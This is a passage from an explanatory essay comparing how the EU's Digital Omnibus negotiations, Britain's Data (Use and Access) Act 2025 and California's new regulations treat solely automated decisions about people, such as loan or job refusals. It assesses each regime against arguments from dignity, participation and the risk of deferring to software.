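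Governments did not adopt the draft in June. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that a group led by Germany asked for more time and that the Council took the item off its agenda. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Council agreed on its position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Rudl's and White's accounts both concentrate on cookies, pseudonymised data and the use of personal data to train AI. Neither mentions Article 22, so the rule on automated decisions does not seem to have been a major point of conflict by then.

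In February, the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities sit, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion. According to White, they opposed the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. The definition affects automated decisions because Article 22 is part of a law that covers only personal data. Under a narrower definition, an online shop might quote a higher price to a visitor it couldn't identify and then say it held no personal data about her. The Council's position keeps the existing definition.

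The European Parliament has not yet settled its position. *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* (Tar, 2026) reported in June that a draft from the civil liberties committee would delete several of the Commission's proposals to relax the GDPR. A later joint draft with the industry committee largely kept that draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl expects Parliament to agree on a position in February 2027, after which it can negotiate with the Council. Until the two adopt a new text, the 2016 version of Article 22 applies.

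### Britain's move to permission with review

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a more permissive rule. A British lender no longer needs a contract, a statute or consent before its software refuses an applicant. It can rely on nearly any lawful ground for using the applicant's data, including its own legitimate interests. But it must tell applicants about the decision, let them make representations, have a person intervene if they ask, and let them contest the result.

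This is the fourth design, permission with later human review. The arguments from participation and the data shadow still support it, because the applicant can explain the stranger's debt and have someone correct the result. But it largely drops dignity as a reason to restrict automation, since the lender may let a machine judge her first even if she objects, and she gets human consideration only if she asks for it after the refusal.

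The act addresses deference to software more carefully. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The rule would therefore still apply to the lender if an employee merely confirmed a score. But the act doesn't specify what a reviewer must do after the applicant complains, so the lender could meet her request by assigning a reviewer who is just as inclined to trust the software.

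British law remains stricter when a decision uses sensitive data. An insurer generally can't let software refuse a customer on the basis of her medical records unless she explicitly consents or the law provides for it on grounds of substantial public interest. None of the four reasons fully explains this distinction. Software can assess a person's character from her shopping without using sensitive data, and a decision that does use sensitive data, such as her blood type, may not involve her character. The stricter rule makes more sense as a protection against discrimination and the exposure of intimate facts.

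### California's choice between opting out and appealing

California has come closer to a right to object. In 2025 its privacy agency completed regulations for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about work, housing, education, health care and financial services. From 1 January 2027, these businesses must tell people before using the technology on them, explain on request how it reached its result, and in principle let them opt out.

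The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid them, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions resemble those that European authorities set out in 2018, and they address the risk of people deferring to the machine more directly than a bare requirement of human involvement would.

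A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The business's choice determines which reason the rule serves. Someone who finds it degrading to be judged by software can avoid it by opting out. If she can only appeal, the software still judges her first, and a person reviews her case only if she complains. Businesses will probably prefer appeals, because fewer people use them. The loan applicant may gain little from either, since the California statute exempts data that lenders handle under federal financial privacy law.

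In California, an employer can deny job-seekers the opt-out, even without offering an appeal, if it uses the technology only to assess how well applicants would do the job and makes sure that the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. These conditions are close to Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine. An employer that meets them doesn't need the applicant's agreement, whereas in 1992 the European Commission used the example of a job-seeker to show why even a person's agreement couldn't justify leaving the decision to software.
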